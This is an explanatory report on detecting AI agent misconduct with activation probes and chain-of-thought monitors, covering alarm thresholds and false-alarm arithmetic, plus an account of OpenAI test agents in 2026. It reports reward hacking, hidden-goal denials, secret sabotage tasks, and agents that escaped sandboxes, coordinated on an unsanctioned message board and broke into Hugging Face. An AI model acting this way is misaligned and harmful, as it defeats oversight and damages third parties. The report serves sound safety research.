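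Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short attack. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 each have a value of 5 before conversion to a score, and the other 980 each have −1. The average is −0.88, which converts to a score of 0.29, below an alarm threshold of 0.5. If the probe instead averages within short windows and keeps the highest result, the value is 5 and the score is 0.99. A probe that worked roughly this way, with windows of ten tokens, missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts. Keeping the highest result can also cause false alarms, because a long prompt gives the probe many chances to raise one. One variant that Google tested flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

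Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The cheapest accurate arrangement was a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. A cascade using Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. These results informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

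Google's probes detect harmful requests early enough to stop the model from answering them. But this is misconduct by the user, and the researchers did not study whether a probe could flag a response partway through. Their work is good evidence that probes are practical at a very large scale, but much weaker evidence that they can detect a model misbehaving on its own initiative.

### Catching reward hacking while the model writes

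Reward hacking is closer to misconduct by the model itself. A model hacks its reward when it earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by deleting a test that its program fails.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking in the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a detector to tell the two versions' activations apart. The detector used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as a few active features, and a linear classifier that scored every token from those features. It averaged the scores over the tokens and the last four layers, and classified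 the output as reward hacking if the average was at least 0.5.

The researchers then tested the detector on versions of the model it had not encountered, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. They compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, using the F1 score, which is high only when a detector finds most of the cases and most of its flags are right. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across these versions.

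The timing of the signal varied by model. In Llama it was strongest early in the chain of thought and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late if the training data had contained little hacking; otherwise the signal was more even. These patterns held for chains of thought between 64 and 512 tokens long. An operator therefore could not rely on checking every model at the same point.

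Llama's early signal may reflect the model's training to hack rather than predict a particular bad act. The detector was trained to distinguish which version of the model was writing, and a version trained to hack may have distinctive activations from its first word, whatever it goes on to do. If so, the detector would still help a company check a model before release, but an operator could not use it to decide which session to stop.

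In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by labelling individual attempts from a single model. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems, each with up to three rounds of writing and testing. Their prompts openly permitted shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt the model used a shortcut in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts.

In these experiments, an attempt to cheat counted as cheating even if it failed. When the model could edit the tests, detectors trained to flag only successful cheating had AUROCs as low as 0.13 at spotting attempts, far worse than chance, because they had learned to treat failed cheats as good behaviour. An early alarm needs the broader label because it has to go off before anyone knows whether the attempt will work.

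In comparisons between attempts at the same problem, a detector that used only the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.987 once the model had finished writing. Adding simple features of the finished code raised this to 0.997, with a delay of about 8 milliseconds. A copy of Qwen3-8B that read and judged the files scored 0.785.

Jiang and colleagues also applied the activation detector partway through the final round of writing. After 75% of the text, its AUROC was 0.949. They point out that this does "not establish pre-action detection", because they measured progress by the length of the text and the model may already have written the cheating line by then. The AUROC was lower early on, at 0.716 after 25% of the text on problems where the model could not edit the tests. The study therefore mostly shows that the detector recognises cheating the model has already written, and perhaps that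 it predicts some cheating in advance. The 75% result is still useful for interruption, because the cheating code has no effect until the harness runs it.

### Lies and hidden goals

*Telling FIBS* tried to build a more general detector by focusing on lies. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. Most of the transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no answer to an existing conversation. The probe cannot identify lies from the word alone, because "yes" is honest in some transcripts and a lie in others.

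The researchers adapted this lie detector to detect sabotage. After each tool call, their software asks the agent something like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fills in the answer itself, once as "Yes" and once as "No". It then compares the probe's scores for the two answers. If the agent has been working on something other than the user's request, "No" is a lie and the activations should reflect that.

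Researchers tested probes on agents instructed to pursue a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one. In SHADE-Arena, with 700 runs across 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. In BashArena, with 3,140 runs, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These gaps are small, and the text monitors might have done better if they could also read the agent's reasoning. But the probes needed far less compute to run, and they were still improving when the researchers ran out of training data. The probes did much worse on the smallest models.

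The scoring gave credit only for recognising the secret task once the agent had begun it. Another model marked the first step that served the task, and the researchers counted that step and the later ones as positive and every earlier step as negative. The agent had its secret instructions from the beginning, so a probe might have detected the intention several steps earlier, but this test would have counted that as a false alarm.

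The tests on hidden goals come closer to giving advance warning. The researchers used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They asked each model about its real goal and about goals it did not have, and checked whether the probe could separate the false denials from the true ones. A text monitor cannot do this from the denials alone, because the same sentence is true for one model and false for another. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others.

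The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on the eighth model, which was trained to underperform at maths. The researchers think the model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 after they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation. Another model promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. A goal that is dormant in a conversation may therefore produce little signal for a probe to detect.

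A probe that catches a false denial detects a lie as the model tells it. This could warn an operator about later conduct, but only if someone thinks to ask about the right goal while the model represents itself as having it. The probes also did not clearly outperform a simpler method based on the model's odds of answering yes or no. That method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe the researchers used.

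Researchers trained goals into these models, which may make their lies unusually easy to detect. The same study includes a more natural example, models developed in China, which often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. The probes separated these statements from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

### Predicting behaviour that has not begun

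Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether unsafe answers can be predicted in advance, using open reasoning models whose extra training in maths and science had weakened their tendency to refuse harmful requests. When given such a request, these models reason at length and then either refuse or comply. The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the answer would be safe.

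With the whole chain of thought available, the probe had an F1 score of 0.69 on one set of requests to a 7-billion-parameter model, against 0.52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text and 0.27 for informed guessing. With only 100 training examples, it also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of seven computer science graduate students. These readers were misled because the text could include a statement that a request was illegal even when the model went on to fulfil it. The students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as length.

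The probe also worked before the reasoning was complete. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 0.5 with no reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.8 with all of it, and Chan and colleagues judged that it needs about half the reasoning to predict reliably. Probes trained on complete reasoning made better early predictions than probes trained specifically to look ahead, which suggests that the outcome is often settled early.

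This is good evidence that prediction is possible, but the question was narrow. Every request was harmful, and the only uncertainty was whether the model would refuse. An agent doing ordinary work usually does nothing wrong, but it can go wrong in many more ways.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested how well detectors could predict unauthorised actions by agents doing office and computing tasks, such as exporting data or granting access. Each task came in two versions that differed in one fact, such as a line of policy that allowed the action in one and forbade it in the other. The researchers tested the detectors just after the agent had read the deciding fact, and again after it had finished reasoning but before it wrote the tool call. They compared a probe with a text classifier trained for the job and a language model that read the agent's chain of thought.

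| Moment and comparison | Probe | Trained text classifier | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after reading the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Just before the call, against all harmless actions | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Just before the call, against the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

The figures are AUROCs, and those for the chain-of-thought monitor come from about a third of the cases. The first row measures prediction, and the probe's 0.580 is only a little better than chance. The other rows measure something close to recognition, because the agent has already worked out what to do. By then the probe is accurate, but so are the detectors that read text.

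A probe may predict poorly because the outcome is not yet determined. Fayyazi and colleagues sometimes had an agent continue several times from exactly the same state, and found that from some states, some continuations broke the rules and others did not. This can happen because language models choose their words partly at random.

Suppose 100 sessions each have a 40% chance of a violation and another 100 each have a 20% chance. On average, 60 sessions end in a violation and 140 do not. Even a perfect probe could only sort the sessions into these two groups, which would give an AUROC of 0.62. Nobody knows how close 0.58 is to the real limit, but an operator should not assume that better probes will make early prediction about as accurate as late recognition.

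The later moment still comes before the action. Fayyazi and colleagues had their software check every proposed action. When the probe first raised an alarm, the software altered the agent's activations and had the agent write that step again. When the software did this only once, 70% of the violations it had prevented with Gemma 4 came back within six steps. When it kept checking and referred later alarms to a simulated approver, the share of Gemma 4 sessions with a violation fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed all of its authorised work. With another model, gpt-oss, the same procedure reduced the share only from 78% to 60%.

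The probe seems to detect whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised. An agent that wrongly thinks it has permission does not set it off. If the agent at PocketOS believed that deleting the data was a legitimate repair, a probe like this would have missed the most damaging step.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

The alternative to reading activations is to read the chain of thought. The software sends the agent's reasoning and recent actions to another language model, with instructions about what to look for, and that model returns a score or a verdict. This needs no labelled examples, so an operator can start watching for a new problem by describing it in a sentence. The result is also easier to check, because a person can read the passage that raised the alarm, whereas a probe gives only a number.

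An agent may also write out its plan several steps in advance. Fayyazi and colleagues found that just after the agent read the deciding fact, a probe on its activations predicted violations slightly better than its text did. Two actions before the violation, the text was the better predictor, by about 0.05 in AUROC.

The main disadvantage of the chain-of-thought monitor is the computation and time it needs. In the tests, it read about 4,000 tokens for each action, used between 4 and 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn, and took 33 seconds. The probe took less than a tenth of a second. For an agent that makes 300 tool calls, the monitor would add two and three-quarter hours and the probe at most half a minute. A smaller or faster monitor would narrow the gap, but even a few seconds' delay per action gives operators a reason to check only some actions.

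Coverage is harder to compare, because each method misses different things. A chain-of-thought monitor depends on the agent to write down the relevant reasoning. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this by forecasting whether an agent would lie in its final report about a violation it had already committed. Under normal conditions, the probe and the monitor both performed modestly, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.65, and the trained text classifier beat both with 0.76. When the agent had instructions not to mention permissions in its reasoning, the probe reached 0.81 and the monitor stayed at 0.65.

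A monitor's verdicts can also miss information that is present in its own activations. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examined three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether content is safe. Their verdicts on unsafe tool use were no better than chance, even though a direction in their activations responded to it.

Probes need access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally does not have. They also need labelled examples of the behaviour, and may not work in a new setting. Jiang and colleagues selected an activation detector for its accuracy, but its AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.634 in a different coding environment. A variant that had done slightly worse in the original tests scored 0.917 in the new environment.

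For these reasons, Fayyazi and colleagues recommend using a probe on every action and sending only the flagged ones to a slower monitor or a person. If the probe flagged a tenth of the 300 calls, the slow checks would take about 17 minutes instead of nearly three hours. However, the slower monitor never sees actions the probe doesn't flag, even when the agent has described the problem in plain words.

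## Why a good detector may still be a poor alarm

Researchers mostly test internal signals on datasets in which misconduct is common, such as the transcripts in *Telling FIBS*. In ordinary use, catastrophic behaviour would be extremely rare, and an operator would have to respond to each alarm without knowing whether it was true. Sceptics therefore argue that nobody can reliably predict a catastrophe from internal signals, even when AUROCs are high.

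The objection that a good detector may still be a poor alarm combines several claims. Most alarms for rare events are false, and a long task gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. A threshold that works on one set of tasks may fail on another. Researchers may lack the right examples to train or test a detector. A detector that works today may also stop working when the model changes. Most of these problems would also affect a monitor that reads text or actions.

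### Rare catastrophes and frequent false alarms

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks, 10 of which would end in catastrophe if nobody stepped in. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless tasks, or about 10,000, so fewer than 0.1% of its alarms are true.

The detector is still informative, because a task it flags is about 90 times as likely to be catastrophic as a task picked at random. Under the stopping rule, p > C/(B + C), acting on these alarms is worthwhile if averting one catastrophe saves more than about 1,100 needless stops cost. The harm averted would have to exceed about $111,000 if each stop costs $100, or about $11 million if each costs $10,000, which is still small for a catastrophe.

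So the low share of true alarms is not in itself a reason to ignore them, and trying to raise it can make things worse. A stricter threshold might reduce the false-positive rate to 0.01% but also reduce the detection rate to 30%. The detector would then raise 3 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 3% would be true. The company would avoid 9,900 needless stops but miss 7 catastrophes instead of 1.

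The harder problem is that people may start to ignore the alarms when so few are true. The usual remedy is to add a second, slower check after the first. If that check also has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so roughly one in 13 is true. But if both checks make errors on the same unusual tasks, and the second clears only half of the false alarms, 5,000 false alarms remain. The second check is more likely to make different mistakes if it uses different evidence, such as actions instead of activations.

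Companies already build layered monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computation, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Layered monitors can need much less computation when the first layer is a probe. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested consulted a language model on only about 8% of prompts.

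An operator can keep the number of alarms manageable even at a large scale. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of sessions by the company's coding agents in five months. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts, many of them in deliberate tests, and none raised an alert at the highest level. A false-positive rate of 1% would have produced about 100,000 false alarms for every ten million sessions. But a low number of alarms is reassuring only if the monitor misses few real problems, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

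### Responses cheaper than a full stop

An operator can also reduce the cost of a false alarm by responding in stages. A first alarm might only pause one tool call for an automatic check. A second might take away the agent's permission to delete or send anything, and only a confirmed problem would end the session. If the first response costs 10 cents, 10,000 false alarms cost $1,000, and the operator can afford a sensitive detector.

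Even a mild response can still do harm, however. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's record whether its run would fail. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the conversation. On a set of research questions, undoing actions reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% but left another's at 70%.

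The result depends on how often the intervention rescues a failing run and how often it ruins a good one. If r is the share of failing runs it rescues, d the share of successful runs it ruins, and p the share of runs that would fail anyway, intervening helps when

p > d/(r + d).

The same stopping rule applies here, with r, the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue, in place of the harm averted, and d, the share of successful runs they ruin, in place of the harm from a needless stop. In a trial on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the interventions would help only if more than 82% of runs were failing. About 89% of runs were failing, and the best-supported gain in the full test was 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring r and d on about 50 tasks before using any such system.

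The study's interventions were meant to save the task, which is harder than preventing harm. A safety stop succeeds if it prevents the harm, even if the task goes unfinished. The study is therefore a better argument against correcting an agent mid-task than against pausing it. Pausing also needs to be tested, since some agents may resume badly.

### Many chances to raise a false alarm

If a detector checks every step of a task and wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless ten-step task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over 20 steps, the chance rises to 64%. A harmless task with 300 tool calls would almost certainly set the detector off. To keep the false alarm rate for the whole 300-step task at 5%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 5,850.

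These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent, which they often are not. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) puts the share of harmless ten-step tasks that raise an alarm between 5%, if the same feature of a task triggers the detector at every step, and 50%, if no task raises more than one alarm. The true figure depends on how errors cluster within tasks, so more data on single steps cannot determine it.

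The best solution is to choose the threshold using whole tasks. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* for monitors that score a model's output as it appears. They collect harmless outputs, find the most suspicious score each one reached, and set the threshold so that only a small share of the outputs would have raised an alarm. With 100 harmless outputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the simplest version of their method allows four alarms rather than five, to leave a margin for chance.

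In tests on maths solutions and harmful conversations, this method kept false alarms within the chosen limits. When it caught a wrong maths solution, it flagged it about halfway through, on average. Detection varied with the quality of the scores. A checking model trained for the job caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset, while a general-purpose one caught fewer than 80% in another.

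Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the checking model with the writing model's own confidence in each word, which takes almost no extra computation. With false alarms limited to 30%, detection of wrong maths solutions fell from over 90% to about 50%. Calibration can limit false alarms, but it doesn't make a signal better at distinguishing wrong solutions from correct ones.

### Gao's test of alarm thresholds

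Gao applied a similar procedure to activation detectors in four settings. In each, Gao trained the detector on one set of cases and set the threshold using a separate set of harmless cases. The procedure aimed for 95% confidence that the false-positive rate would be at most 5%, or 10% in a looser version. Gao then tested the detector on new cases without changing the threshold.

| What the detector had to predict or recognise | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | Actual false alarms at the 10% setting |
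|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.94 | 50% | 65% | 2% |
| A refusal, before the model starts to answer | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| An agent obeying instructions planted in a tool result | 0.80 | 5% | 53% | 19% |
| A browser agent failing at its task | 0.87 | No threshold possible | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |

The table covers the main detector that used activations alone. No detector of this type reached Gao's target of catching 80% at both settings, and neither did those that combined activations with text.

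In the third setting, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B had just read a tool result that contained planted instructions, and the detector had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Gao ran each case ten times. A second version of the detector, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 when Gao scored each run separately. At the 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once.

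This can happen because a strict threshold depends only on the harmless cases with the highest scores. For example, if 92 of 100 harmless cases score below 50, the other 8 score above 90, and several harmful cases all score 70, then each harmful case outranks 92 of the harmless ones and the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags at most 5 harmless cases has to be above 90, so it misses every harmful case. Gao's test was also stricter than the AUROC because a case counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts triggered the detector.

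The 10% setting failed in a different way. The main activation detector raised false alarms in 18.7% of the cases with harmless attempts, and one that also used text raised them in 20%. If the new cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, a rate of 18.7% or more would have occurred less than once in 500 tests, so the new cases must have differed in some way that affected the detector. A detector that used only text and other visible information also reached 20%, so the problem was not limited to detectors that use activations.

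In the fourth setting, which used customer-management software, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for choosing a threshold. Setting one that at most 5% of harmless cases would exceed requires at least 59. The strictest threshold the data can support is the highest score among the harmless cases. If 5% of all harmless cases scored above some level, the chance that m independent cases would all fall below it is 0.95ᵐ. That chance is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.9% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that gives 95% confidence.

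The same calculation gives 299 cases for a false-positive rate of 1% and about 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%. A company that records millions of sessions could collect that many harmless cases, but it would have to collect them again whenever the work changed. A benchmark with a few dozen tasks is too small, and repeating its tasks would not help because the repeats are not independent.

Gao does not conclude that activation detectors always fail. Adding activations to a text-based detector raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests, and from 61% to 72% for refusals. The test with planted instructions covered one small model and one kind of attack, and it had 38 harmful cases, below the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance. Its results also changed a lot with the number of attempts per case.

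Developers might get better alarms by training detectors for the strict thresholds they intend to use. In one exploratory test on refusals, this reduced the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% setting from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The approach is promising but unproven, since a version designed for the 5% setting did worse than the original detector.

### What activations can add to the text

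Gao also proves a limit on the information in activations. A model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure. If O is everything the model has read so far, including its own earlier words, the activations are A = f(O). Anyone who knows O and the procedure f can work out A, so A provides no further information about a later outcome Y. In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

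Any alarm rule that uses activations therefore has an equivalent that gets the same result by running the same calculation on the complete input. This counts against the idea that activations record private intentions that nobody could work out from the input.

But the proof is little help in choosing a monitor. The answer to a long multiplication also adds no information to the question, but having it saves the work of calculating it. A text monitor might have to repeat much of the model's calculation to find what a probe can read directly, and a monitor of limited size may be unable to do so. The proof also assumes that the text monitor has the whole input. A monitor that receives only the agent's actions lacks part of O, so the activations can give it new information.

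### The shortage of trustworthy examples

A measured detection rate is reliable only if the test cases are labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. Applying the label requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

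Some deceptive behaviour may be just a reflex. A dog that has learned to whine at the door when it wants to play may not know that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for bias against some nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically. It might have planned to hide the bias or just picked up a habit of describing these applicants harshly.

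Tests can also count role-play as dishonesty. In one common test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, and assured the president that all the documents were secure. The test's rules count this as dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When asked who would be likely to send such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

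A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it continued to claim to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. That claim was a lie only if the model still believed it was Gemini.

Mislabelled examples can make a useless detector look good. Suppose that, of 100 transcripts labelled "deceptive", 80 are really role-play and 20 are deliberate deception. A detector that recognises only role-play would appear to catch 80% of the deception, but it would catch none of the deliberate deception that an operator cares about. A perfect detector of deliberate deception would appear to catch only 20%.

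Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. Researchers can look for statements that the model knows to be false, as *Telling FIBS* did, but they must still establish what the model knows. They can also label a case as deceptive when the chain of thought states the plan. This is sound for current models, but it labels as honest any deception that the model did not write down. A detector trained and tested on such labels might recognise only talk about deceiving.

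A detector that correctly labels deception would still miss some dangers. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that a detector of inner conflict can miss a model that has no such conflict.

No one has a recorded example of an AI system causing a catastrophe. Developers can train detectors on simulations and on lesser misconduct, but they cannot check how well those detectors would recognise a real catastrophe. Examples of some lesser failures are also unavailable in advance because, as Sheahan (2026) points out in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, some problems arise only after a model meets the full range of real use.

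The most practical reply is to detect narrower behaviour that people can label from the facts, such as using a password without permission or cheating on a test. Many routes to catastrophe would pass through acts like these, and the acts are common enough to study. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that can detect it in real time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a less encouraging assessment in December 2025, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). It wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. Even if that is right, a probe can work well on one narrow behaviour, but an operator would need many such probes and would still leave some behaviours uncovered.

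### When the model changes

A probe depends on exactly how a model represents things, and companies change their models often. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, altered the models in routine ways and tested the unchanged probes again. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. After fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests.

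A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger drop in detection at the threshold. Across all the updates, probes that detect high-stakes requests lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but a median of nearly 12 percentage points in detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The signal had usually moved rather than disappeared. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 outdated probes by realigning the activations, without any newly labelled examples. These were small models with modest updates, and a completely new model might need new probes. But the result supports rechecking every probe after fine-tuning, before the changed model is redeployed.

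Chain-of-thought monitors are easier to carry over to a new model because they read ordinary language. They are also useful now. Henry quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The company made that judgement in hindsight, and a full assessment would also count the false alarms from the same period.

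Chains of thought may not remain a useful source of evidence. Smith and colleagues expect that future models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, or may not reason in natural language at all. Rewarding or penalising the content of a chain of thought during training can also make it misleading, so developers who want it to stay informative have a reason to avoid doing so. Deliberate attempts to avoid detection can degrade any of these monitors.

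### Alarms based on actions

Internal signals are fragile, so an operator should not make every stop depend on them. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an alarm that uses only an agent's recorded actions and the feedback it receives. They trained a small network on finished runs from four sets of tasks, labelled only as successes or failures, to update its estimate of the risk of failure after each step. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the alarm warned of failure in 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the set of tasks. In one example, the first warning came at step 13 of 20.

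These were ordinary failures, such as a phone that still could not send picture messages after the agent tried to fix it. The method is trained on many completed failures, so, like a probe, it has too few catastrophic examples to learn from. Runs marked as successful can also include misconduct. When Huang and colleagues checked customer-service runs against five explicit rules, they found violations in 21 of the 265 that the benchmark had marked as successful.

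An explicit rule about a dangerous action can be written without examples of catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 of the original 1,000,000 tasks include a request to delete something permanently, and that 8 of the 10 catastrophes would begin with such a request. If every permanent deletion required confirmation, a reviewer would see those 8 requests and 992 that did not need confirmation, which is about a tenth of the number of false alarms the detector raised. The reviewer would still have to recognise the bad requests, but would know exactly what the agent was about to do.

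The rule misses the other two catastrophes because nobody put those actions on the list. A probe that reacts to unauthorised conduct in general might catch them, even if it is too unreliable to stop an agent by itself. An operator could use it to choose which unlisted actions to hold for review, and leave the listed ones to the rule.

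## What the recorded incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the problem more than six weeks earlier. OpenAI later published a technical report with a dated list of events, so readers can ask at each point what people knew, who could have stopped the agents and what would have been lost by stopping them.

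### A message board nobody planned

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what the agents' code can reach. Most of the agents in this case were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they shared an internal server from which they could download software packages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a data file that its task required, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and beginning to leave their own.

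As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody noticed the first note. Even if someone had, one stray file would have been a weak reason to stop a training run. The sensible precaution was the much smaller step of keeping agents from writing to a server they only needed to download from.

On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. This was the first real chance to intervene, because the team now knew that the agents could reach both each other and the internet. It could have asked the researchers in charge to pause the run, which would have delayed it somewhat, or asked for the server to be closed until someone had repaired it. OpenAI removed the server from this research environment in July, so the work could evidently continue without it.

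There had been almost no damage by the end of May, which probably made waiting look harmless. But these were training runs, and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced the model behind the July attack. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages had stayed fairly level, but serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Probing of the surrounding infrastructure had also increased. So the delay probably let a model learn habits that cleaning up a server could not remove, and that it carried into July.

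### The alarm of 27 June

The later events took place during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent must break into a piece of practice software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

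That advice is hard to defend under the stopping rule, p > C/(B + C). If ending the run would have wasted $1 million of computing and averted $20 million of harm, stopping would have been worthwhile if the chance of serious trouble was above about 5%. Those figures are invented, but an evaluation is among the things an AI company can interrupt with the least loss, since no customer depends on it and staff can run it again. The responders had also already confirmed what the agents were doing. They may have thought the hacking was part of the test, since the agents had been told to hack something. Any monitor of such a test has the same difficulty, because the permitted conduct looks a lot like the forbidden kind.

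The agents' activity crashed the server late on 4 July. Investigators found the administrator-level break-in the next day. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and built a clean replacement. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. According to the company, the leaders responsible for the response did not yet realise that a message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified one eight days before the investigation.

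Staff made a poor decision on 27 June despite having good information, and their superiors made another on 7 July without information that colleagues already had. Pausing would have been less disruptive on 7 July, because evaluations had already stopped and could have stayed stopped for another week with no loss beyond the delay. Instead, OpenAI repaired the fault it could see and restarted the evaluations before finding out why agents had been attacking the server, which shows the danger of restarting too soon after an interruption.

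### The breach and the late alert

Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that evening they had a new message board. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), records 53 agents and 1,188 messages on the main board in its first three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

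OpenAI had unknowingly supplied many of the recruits by launching more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Freezing new launches would therefore have kept the group smaller without interrupting any agent already at work. Nobody ordered a freeze because nobody was reading what the agents wrote.

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them. Early on 11 July, agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's own systems, and that afternoon they began running commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had gone from controlling one small part of a machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A security team that read its logs once a day could have missed the whole escalation, so this is good evidence that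 some AI behaviour moves too fast for ordinary oversight.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process killed them. Activity then fell sharply, though this may be partly because the agents had been finding little of use to them. The agents still running went on collecting credentials that day and copied source code on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out. Stopping part of the group seems to have slowed it without ending the harm, although one accident is limited evidence about interruption.

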